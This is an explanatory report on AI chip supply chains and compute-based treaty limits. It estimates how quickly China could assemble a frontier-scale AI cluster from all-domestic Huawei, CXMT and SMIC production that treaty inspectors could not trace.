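# How long China would need to build a frontier-scale AI cluster from all-domestic chips

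## What is being counted, and why would a treaty care?

Several research groups have drafted international agreements to halt or slow the development of the most powerful AI systems, and most of the drafts rely on controlling hardware. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are packaged processors built for the repetitive arithmetic inside AI models. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each and few firms can make them, so an authority that knew where the chips were could check what their owners did with them. Software and research ideas are much harder to track.

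One of the more detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants to stop work toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate existing chips, track new ones from production onward, and forbid anyone to keep more than a small number outside monitored facilities. Tracking chips would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that developers can spread one training run over many modest sites and that a covert site may be hard to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch.

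The supply chain for advanced AI chips is very narrow. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty and verification proposals and judges that this concentration makes control over new chips feasible today. In the worst case, governments could halt production because so few plants exist.

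China's own supply chain is the exception. Export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and a separate set of manufacturers now makes its Ascend AI chips. Huawei accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025, but inspectors who watched TSMC, the memory makers and ASML would miss any chip made without any of them.

### From wafer to accelerator

Chipmakers start with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. A fabrication plant, or fab, builds circuits on it layer by layer. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, a lithography machine projects ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and other tools etch away the material that the pattern leaves bare. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the sequence at hundreds of steps, with a risk of defects throughout.

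Lithography limits how fine the circuits can be. Without EUV machines, Chinese fabs rely on older, imported immersion DUV scanners. To draw features smaller than these scanners can print at once, a fab exposes the same layer several times, a method called multipatterning. Each extra exposure takes scanner time that could have gone to another wafer. Using this method, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre in its best mass-production process, against about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia.

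The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies and tests them. The share that work is the yield, and it falls steeply with size. If defects land at random with density $D$, a die of area $A$ escapes all of them with probability

$$Y = e^{-DA}.$$

Epoch illustrates the effect with a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies, which are close to the largest a lithography machine can print, would work at the same defect density. Huawei seems to have designed around this by using smaller dies. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies (the ones that do the arithmetic) of about 665 mm² each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026, which depends on SMIC, has two of about 400 mm² each.

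For those areas, the formula gives yields of 18% and 35%. Ignoring waste at the wafer's round edge, one wafer would supply about 19 good larger dies or 62 good smaller ones. Epoch chose the 70% for illustration, so the exact figures mean little, but they show how much any estimate of Chinese output depends on the assumed yield.

Logic dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply them with data fast enough. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies and connecting them with vertical wires through the silicon. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks and the logic dies on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with dense wiring. A mistake at this stage ruins parts that had already passed testing. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch assumes for earlier Ascend chips, the 62 good dies form 31 pairs, which make about 25 working accelerators.

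An accelerator needs all its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many can be made. Epoch thinks that for Huawei this is currently HBM, which the Chinese memory maker CXMT has only begun to produce in quantity. One version of the new chip, the 950PR, probably uses slower memory instead of HBM, of a kind that CXMT already makes in volume.

The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer start at SMIC to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

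### H100-equivalents

AI chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to measure computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a public database, compares chips at 8-bit precision because AI companies now widely use that format. Most chips, including the H100, run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the choice rarely changes the ratio much. Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, and the Ascend 950DT, the HBM version of Huawei's 2026 chip, counts as about half of one.

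Peak speed is how fast a chip's arithmetic units could run if data always arrived on time, which it often doesn't. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, compares Nvidia's H100 and H200. The two chips have the same logic die and processing performance, so they count the same by peak speed. But the H200 has six stacks of newer HBM where the H100 has five, and the institute rates it the better chip for inference, which means running a finished model.

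Epoch's index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, taking into account its memory and chip-to-chip links. The Russian trade press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on this index, far more than the ratio of their peak 8-bit speeds. However, the index ignores software, and when Epoch checked it against a real model, the GB300 delivered about half of the predicted throughput.

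These omissions can make a Chinese chip's H100e rating too low or too high. The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but comparable memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and logic), so its rating understates its performance on work limited mainly by memory. The effect of networking is harder to judge. Training spreads one model over thousands of chips, which lose time whenever they wait for one another. Huawei already connects 384 chips in a single high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and it plans systems of 8,192. Epoch notes that a system of that size cannot give all its chips full-speed connections at once, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows training.

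Software is a clearer disadvantage for Huawei. Developers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, a mature set of tools, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese software ecosystems as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

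The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C's performance at 60% of an H100's. Epoch's totals for 2026 imply that it is about 80% on paper. If both figures are right, the chip delivers about a quarter less than its rated performance in use.

A stock of Ascend chips is therefore probably less useful for training than its H100e total implies. H100e is still the practical unit, because anyone can compute it from a data sheet and treaty drafts set limits in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or operations per second (FLOP/s).

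### Three meanings of "domestic"

Public estimates of "Chinese AI chips" often group products with very different origins, including some whose logic dies were not made in China. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through a shell company, according to Epoch. A count of Huawei's sales therefore overstates what Chinese fabs made.

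For chips made in Chinese fabs, what a treaty's inspectors could learn from outside China depends on where the memory and chipmaking tools came from.

| Logic die | Chipmaking tools | Memory | Trail outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese fab | Foreign | Foreign | Memory sales and tool deliveries |
| Chinese fab | Foreign | Chinese | Tool deliveries |
| Chinese fab | Chinese | Chinese | None from chip, memory or tool suppliers |

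The supply of foreign memory gives inspectors the best count of chips. Each 910C uses 128 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or eight 16 GB stacks. Epoch estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million of these stacks before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, enough for at most 1.6 million 910Cs. Anyone with the three memory makers' sales records can make the same calculation, though smuggling makes the result less certain.

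Once an AI chip's memory is made in China, only the chipmaking tools can be traced. Their makers know how many scanners, etchers and bonding machines they delivered, and to whom. Those numbers put an upper bound on how many wafers a country can process, but they are a much weaker guide to how many AI chips it makes, because the same fab can make phone processors. A ban on new deliveries also doesn't stop the machines already installed. The same product can be made with either domestic or foreign memory. Epoch, for example, expects Huawei to build some of this year's 950DTs with Chinese HBM and others with smuggled foreign HBM.

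The all-domestic chips that matter most here are those made entirely with Chinese tools, memory and packaging. Treaty monitors could not track them through any foreign maker of chips, memory or tools, although imported chemicals or blank wafers might leave a fainter trace. Making such chips requires Chinese replacements for many foreign machines. For stacking dies alone, Epoch lists Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron, DISCO, EV Group and Besi as leading toolmakers, and none of them is Chinese. Chinese substitutes have begun to appear, including a bonding machine for this work that the toolmaker Naura unveiled in March 2026. Epoch sorts Huawei's output by where the memory comes from but not by where the tools come from, so its figures don't show how many chips are in this group.

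### All-domestic does not mean unmonitored

A fab equipped with Chinese tools is still very large and has a known owner. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, China would lead the coalition jointly with the United States. It could declare a fab of this kind and admit inspectors, who would count its output as they would in Taiwan. The draft would also halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt that rule in their own analysis. They consider covert fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible today because the plants are too big and complex to build in secret.

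All-domestic production removes the independent check on a fab's declared output, because inspectors cannot compare it with the records of foreign memory suppliers. They have only the fab's declarations and whatever they can observe on site. A fab that reported a 25% yield while achieving 35% could divert more than a quarter of its good dies without creating a discrepancy in its wafer count.

The quantity that matters is therefore the unmonitored stream, the part of all-domestic output that inspectors do not track. It could range from zero, under a treaty with full access, to the entire all-domestic output, if China stayed outside the treaty or expelled the inspectors.

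That stream would become dangerous when the stock of untracked chips reached the target, here either 150,000 or 1 million H100e. Each year, the stock loses the chips that stop being usable and gains the new ones that the fabs complete.

The time needed to build the cluster depends heavily on how fast chip production grows. If production doubles every year, each year's chips outnumber those of all previous years combined, so a small first year causes little delay. If production stays flat, losses rise with the stock until they equal each year's output. The stock then stops growing and never reaches a target above that level.

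## How much computing power counts as dangerous or frontier-scale?

Nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a dangerous AI system, so people who draft treaties have had to guess, and their guesses differ by a factor of a thousand. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only four set numerical limits. The others concentrate on verification.

Most of the limits apply to the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP. Some apply to the speed of the hardware, measured in FLOP/s, which converts directly into a number of chips. A speed of 10^17 FLOP/s is about 100 H100e, and 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000.

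MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved them in writing. Anyone with a group of chips totaling more than 16 H100e would have to keep it in a declared facility.

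*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is far more permissive. It would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require registration from 10^25 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, uses the same two training thresholds but sets tighter limits on computing speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" and suggests 10^25 FLOP as a possible limit.

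| Proposal | Training limit | Training oversight from | Speed limit | Hardware oversight from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | none given | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100e), as an example | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100e) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100e) |
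| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100e), for running a model | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100e) |

Similar figures in the table can mean different things. Aguirre's speed limit caps the rate at which one AI system may compute while it produces output, not the size of a data centre, so a company could own more than 100,000 H100e as long as no single system used them all at once. He also counts training compute broadly, so a small model's total includes the training of any large model whose outputs it learned from.

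The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least definite. Koopmanschap and Barten list their 10^25 FLOP threshold as a prohibition, but the original paper gives it only as an example of an "initial ceiling" that would trigger "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the group may well have intended a prohibition. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise the number regularly and lower it whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less compute.

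The limits differ a thousandfold partly because their drafters have different goals. Aguirre wants to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in every domain. When he wrote, no system had used 10^27 FLOP. He accepts that a limit this high probably wouldn't stop AI that could badly disrupt society, and he relies on legal liability and licensing to deal with that risk. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress earlier, before AI can automate AI research.

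The MIRI draft also requires declaring any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues added this rule to make it harder to spread an illegal run over several small sets of chips. It would affect Chinese chips in particular. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 GB, so eleven of them would exceed the limit even though their combined speed is only about 9 H100e.

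Governments also use compute thresholds in rules, to trigger reporting and safety duties rather than bans. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change that threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out.

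### How long a training run takes

A limit in FLOP becomes a number of chips only after someone fixes how long the run may last. The time a run takes is

$$t = \frac{F}{N \times s \times u},$$

where $F$ is the FLOP in the run, $N$ is the number of H100e and $s$ is the speed of one H100, which is 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The last term, $u$, is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually sustain.

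Sixteen H100e, the most someone could keep outside a declared facility, would take four years to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation (about 8 × 10^15 operations a second). Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume training at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 runs twice as fast. They call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". On those assumptions, 16 chips would reach the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold in about a week.

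At the other end of the scale, Epoch AI put the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer who wanted to finish such a run in 100 days, at 40% utilisation, would need

$$N = \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{(100 \times 86{,}400) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4} \approx 146{,}000 \text{ H100e}.$$

This answer is sensitive to the assumptions. With 8-bit training, the run would need only about 73,000 H100e. Letting the run last 200 days would also halve the number. Weak chips or immature software would raise it. The figures in the previous section imply that the Ascend 910C delivers about a quarter less than its rating. If training on a large cluster had the same shortfall, utilisation would drop from 40% to 30% and the run would need about 195,000 H100e.

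### Why MIRI set its limits so low

A 10^24 FLOP training run costs around a million dollars. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more computing power than that, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft would let people keep using those models. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of many of them, and nobody can recall the copies. The 10^23 limit on post-training is meant to stop anyone from improving them substantially.

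MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the ceiling is so low. Ideally, a treaty would limit what AI systems can do rather than their training compute, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, and inspectors can check the total from outside by monitoring the chips.

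FLOP is a poor guide to danger, though. Scaling laws are observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and how accurately it predicts text it has not seen. MIRI points out that nobody can tell from a text-prediction score whether a model can design a weapon or automate AI research. Scaling laws also apply only when algorithms and data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly.

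MIRI also thinks that existing models may be close to having dangerous abilities. It cites AI companies' statements that they can no longer rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

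The treaty would also take time to negotiate, and MIRI imagines it entering into force one or two years after publication. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would by then train a model as capable as one that needed 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at publication. DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model of early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24. The ceiling would therefore probably allow new models about as good as the better open models of 2025, which makes it less severe than it looks.

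A low limit is harder to enforce. MIRI admits that a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000, and that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 chips. But it gave enforceability little weight and set the lower bound mostly to avoid covering ordinary people, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many.

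A critic of the 16-chip limit has calculated that 16 chips at 50% utilisation would need almost 2,000 years to match a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run. They also lack the memory to train a frontier model. No run of that size has caused a catastrophe, so the critic argues that a treaty could safely allow more chips. Even with a tenfold improvement in algorithms, 64 chips would need about 50 years to reach the 2025 frontier.

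MIRI replies that the critic compares the chips with the wrong number. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times lower than the critic's number, and MIRI calculates that 16 chips would take 730 days to reach that threshold. MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks inspectors might notice it.

MIRI and its critic agree that the frontier models of 2025 are not dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI still wants the limit set far below them because it can't tell how far above them the danger begins, and because better algorithms would shrink any margin. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the critic's tenfold margin would last about two years and MIRI's 500-fold margin between five and six. Both would last much longer if the treaty's ban on AI research worked, which MIRI is counting on.

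### Three marks: 10,000, 150,000 and 1 million H100e

The smallest thresholds are too low to be useful targets for a country that makes its own chips. At the illustrative yields in the previous section, one wafer of Ascend 950-sized dies gives about 25 working accelerators, or roughly 12 H100e if they are the HBM version. Two wafers would exceed the 16 H100e threshold, and about 80 would exceed the 1,000 H100e at which Aguirre would require remote permission. Even a weak domestic industry could produce that much quickly. Distinguishing a small stock of chips from one that would let its owner compete with the leading AI companies requires larger thresholds.

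The lowest of the three thresholds used here is 10,000 H100e, the size at which a hidden facility becomes hard to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten put its power draw at about 10 MW, which requires cooling equipment that stands out on such a small building. They cite a test in which an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and none of the data centres in it were deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e whose builders try to conceal them.

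A cluster of 10,000 H100e could exceed the MIRI limit in three days, but it would need four years for a training run as large as the largest of 2025. Its computing speed equals the limit that Miotti and colleagues propose. A cluster this size would violate any proposal with a lower hardware limit, but it could not produce a leading AI model in a reasonable time.

The 150,000 mark is the 146,000 H100e calculated above, rounded up. A country with that many working chips could repeat the largest training run of 2025 in a little over three months. It would also have 50% more chips than Aguirre would let one AI system use.

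The largest clusters of late 2026 are much larger than that. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres lists Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest operating site, with a power capacity of about 946 MW. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about 1 kW per H100e, that is enough for roughly 950,000 H100s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the true H100e capacity is probably higher. The 1 million mark is therefore a stock about as large as the biggest single site today.

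Extrapolating from the growth of training runs gives a similar number. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that pace has held since 2025, the largest runs of 2026 would use 2 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Finishing one in 100 days at 40% utilisation would take about 585,000 to 730,000 H100e. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so a million is a reasonable round figure for a company at the frontier.

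The table applies the formula to each mark, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. Training at 8-bit precision would halve every time in it.

| Size of training run | 10,000 H100e | 150,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (lowest proposed ban) | 3 days | 5 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU systemic-risk threshold) | 29 days | 2 days | 7 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest runs of 2025) | 4 years | 98 days | 15 days |
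| 10^27 FLOP (highest proposed ban) | 8 years | 195 days | 29 days |

The shortest times are theoretical, since no developer could spread a small run efficiently over a million chips. Still, they show that the choice of treaty limit hardly matters once a country has a large stock of chips. A country with 150,000 H100e could exceed even the highest limit within seven months, and one with a million could do it in a month. The choice matters much more for a country with 10,000 H100e, which could exceed the lowest limit in days but would need eight years to exceed the highest.

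These thresholds describe a country's total stock of working chips, which would not all have to be in one building. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which developers split a large training run between sites using about a hundredth of the usual communication bandwidth and still got a model of comparable quality. If that holds for frontier-scale runs, a country could divide 150,000 H100e among 15 sites of 10,000 each, which is near the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

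The 150,000 figure is better supported than the 1 million figure because it comes from an estimate of a real training run and a formula whose inputs anyone can vary. The 1 million figure depends on a conversion from power to chips and on a growth trend that may have changed. Because the frontier keeps moving, a stock of either size that takes until 2032 to build may match the leading clusters of 2025 or 2026 and still be far behind those of 2032, although falling compute requirements would let it do more than the same stock could do today.

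## How many AI chips can China make now, and how many rely on foreign parts?

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips, or about 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), enough for almost six clusters of 150,000 H100e. But more than a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and most of the others have memory too slow for some of the most important AI work.

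Epoch works out how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
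| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The chip counts come from Epoch. The last column uses Epoch's speed ratings, which come to 0.505 H100e per Ascend 950 and about 0.79 per 910C.

Without the 510,000 chips that use foreign HBM, the total falls by about 380,000 H100e to 500,000. Without the 950PRs as well, it falls to 120,000, less than a seventh of the headline figure. Which of these two figures matters depends on what the 950PR can do.

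Some of the 910Cs have foreign logic dies too. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, enough for up to 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per chip. They expected the stock to run out by about mid-2026, so an unknown share of this year's 910Cs may contain TSMC dies instead of Chinese-made ones.

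### The foreign memory was mostly a one-time stock

The 430,000 figure for the 910C comes from an inventory calculation. Epoch AI starts with the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms acquired before the US restrictions and assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made roughly 300,000 of the older 910B, which uses four stacks, and 610,000 of the 910C, which uses eight. If packaging ruined a fifth of the chips, this production used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for another 280,000 units of the 910C at the same packaging yield. Epoch adds 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved part of the stockpile for 2026.

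Huawei's statements are at least compatible with this. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports the company's claim that over 1,000 910C "super-nodes" are in use. If each is the standard 384-chip system, they contain over 384,000 chips, which fits within Epoch's total for 2025 alone.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so from 2027 the 910C row of the table is limited to what smugglers can supply. The smuggling estimate is the model's least certain number. Epoch inferred it from unusually high revenue at two memory distributors, assuming a price of $15 per GB, and calls the result highly speculative.

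At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack costs $360, but the price has since risen sharply. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker puts the current price at about $4,000 a unit, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If the distributors' prices rose by a similar amount, the same revenue would represent far fewer stacks, and Epoch's figure of 80,000 chips would be too high. According to the investigation, Huawei has also told customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. If so, Huawei probably expects its foreign supply to continue. The investigation's claims rest largely on anonymous sources, and Stan's outlet had not verified them.

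### What a chip with slow memory can do

Half of the chips in Epoch's model are 950PRs, which have the same logic dies as the 950DT but less than half the memory bandwidth (1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4).

The difference in memory speed matters little in prefill, the first stage of running a language model, when the model reads the user's whole prompt at once. The chip does a great deal of arithmetic on each piece of data it loads, so slow memory delays it little. Memory speed matters much more in the second stage, decode, when the model writes its answer one word fragment at a time and the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each fragment. If each step requires reading 100 GB of weights, a 950PR can manage at most 16 steps a second and a 950DT at most 40. A faster processor would not raise these limits, because memory speed sets them. When a chip serves many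 users in the same step, it reads the weights once for all of them, but it also has to read each user's stored context.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* describes the same split, with the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT for decode and training. Patel and colleagues go further, calling slower memory unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work is decode.

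A 950PR could still take part in a training run, but it would spend more time idle. That would lower the utilisation term in the formula for training time by an amount that depends on the model and the software. An operator could also use the 950PRs for prefill and the 950DTs for everything else. For a frontier training run, 120,000 H100e is therefore a cautious estimate of Huawei's 2026 output without foreign memory, and 500,000 H100e is a generous one.

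The generous count has two other weak points. The 750,000 figure is a shipping plan that the press attributed to Huawei, and nobody has published a count of finished chips. Epoch also infers the type of memory from its low bandwidth, a purported photograph in which it sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and the fact that CXMT already made plenty of the slower kind. Huawei describes the memory as its own version of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) lists a Huawei card built on the 950PR as carrying 112 GB of HBM and notes that Huawei doesn't disclose who makes the memory. If it is real HBM, either China produces far more HBM than outside analysts think, or much of the memory is foreign and the 500,000 figure is too high.

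### Is Chinese HBM in production yet?

The estimate of 120,000 H100e with Chinese HBM depends on a forecast of CXMT's HBM production. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, estimates that CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. It forecasts 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

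Epoch AI treats these as rates reached at the end of each year and assumes an HBM wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Chips completed in 2026 therefore use memory wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT's capacity rises evenly, it will average only 8,000 or 9,000 wafers a month over that period, far below the 30,000 expected in December. Epoch says the two timing assumptions cut its 2026 estimate fourfold. Logic dies take longer, eight months by JP Morgan's estimate, so SMIC must have started the wafers for this year's chips by about April.

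Epoch allocates 75% of CXMT's 2026 HBM output to Huawei. It adds a tenth as much from XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, and allocates all of that to Huawei.

CXMT's HBM yields are poor. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of its memory dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. In October 2026, Reuters reported that CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a newer type, within two months at a similar yield of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, The Standard). In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3.

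Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips now looks optimistic. Tom's Hardware reported after CXMT's 30 October results that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume. It could find no confirmation that XMC's line, under construction since early 2024, has produced anything. HBM3E wafers that CXMT starts this autumn will come too late for 2026 chips, so Epoch's figure can be right only if CXMT has been making older HBM3 in volume since last winter. CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, but 240,000 chips would need 960,000 good stacks, far more than a batch of samples.

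Rising prices also suggest that Huawei is short of memory. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites Reuters sources who said in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Epoch had guessed $20,000 for the chip. A company with ample memory would have less reason to charge so much, though strong demand could also explain part of the rise.

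In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. This earlier forecast seems to support Epoch but adds little independent evidence, because Epoch takes its wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis.

### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

Every Ascend chip also needs logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative.

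At the illustrative yields used earlier, Huawei would need only a small part of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's model contain 2.14 million logic dies, and about 2.7 million would have to be made to allow for packaging losses. At 62 good dies per wafer, that takes around 43,000 wafers a year, or 3,600 a month, which is 6% of SMIC's capacity. At half the yield, it would take 12%. This is why Patel and colleagues, like Epoch, think memory is the main constraint.

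Liang and Li (2026) disagree. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a commentary in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, they argue that SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity is a more immediate constraint than chip design. In September, Huawei acknowledged that its production capacity could not meet domestic demand, but it did not say which part of production was short.

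The two views partly address different questions. Patel and colleagues estimate what SMIC could make if it gave Ascend more capacity. They say SMIC had allotted Ascend a fairly low share because small phone processors yield better and make more business sense. Liang and Li consider 15 firms waiting for capacity. SMIC could have enough wafers for Huawei alone but too few for all 15, and it would first have to shift capacity away from phone chips.

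SMIC's published results don't show how many AI chips it can make. The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers every process it runs. Its total capacity equals about 1.1 million 8-inch wafers a month. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area, so 60,000 of them a month would be only about 12% of that capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive also said the quarter's growth came mainly from chips other than CPUs and GPUs.

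Epoch's memory-based estimates of what Huawei can make would not have to change if memory remains scarcer than logic and packaging, but they would be upper bounds if either of those turns out to be the limit.

Press reports on Huawei's plans can be confusing because some count chips and others count dies. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei wanted to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). The same plan included up to 1.6 million dies across all models, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025). At two logic dies per chip, that is around 800,000 chips, compared with Epoch's 1.5 million. Epoch's number is higher partly because of the 950PR, which let Huawei add chips without adding HBM.

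### Cambricon and the others

The relevant figure for a treaty would be China's total output, which includes chips from designers other than Huawei. Huawei's largest rival among the newer firms is Cambricon, a Beijing company whose chips are popular with ByteDance. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg figures, reports that the company aims to produce about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output. Up to 300,000 would be its more advanced Siyuan 590 and 690 chips.

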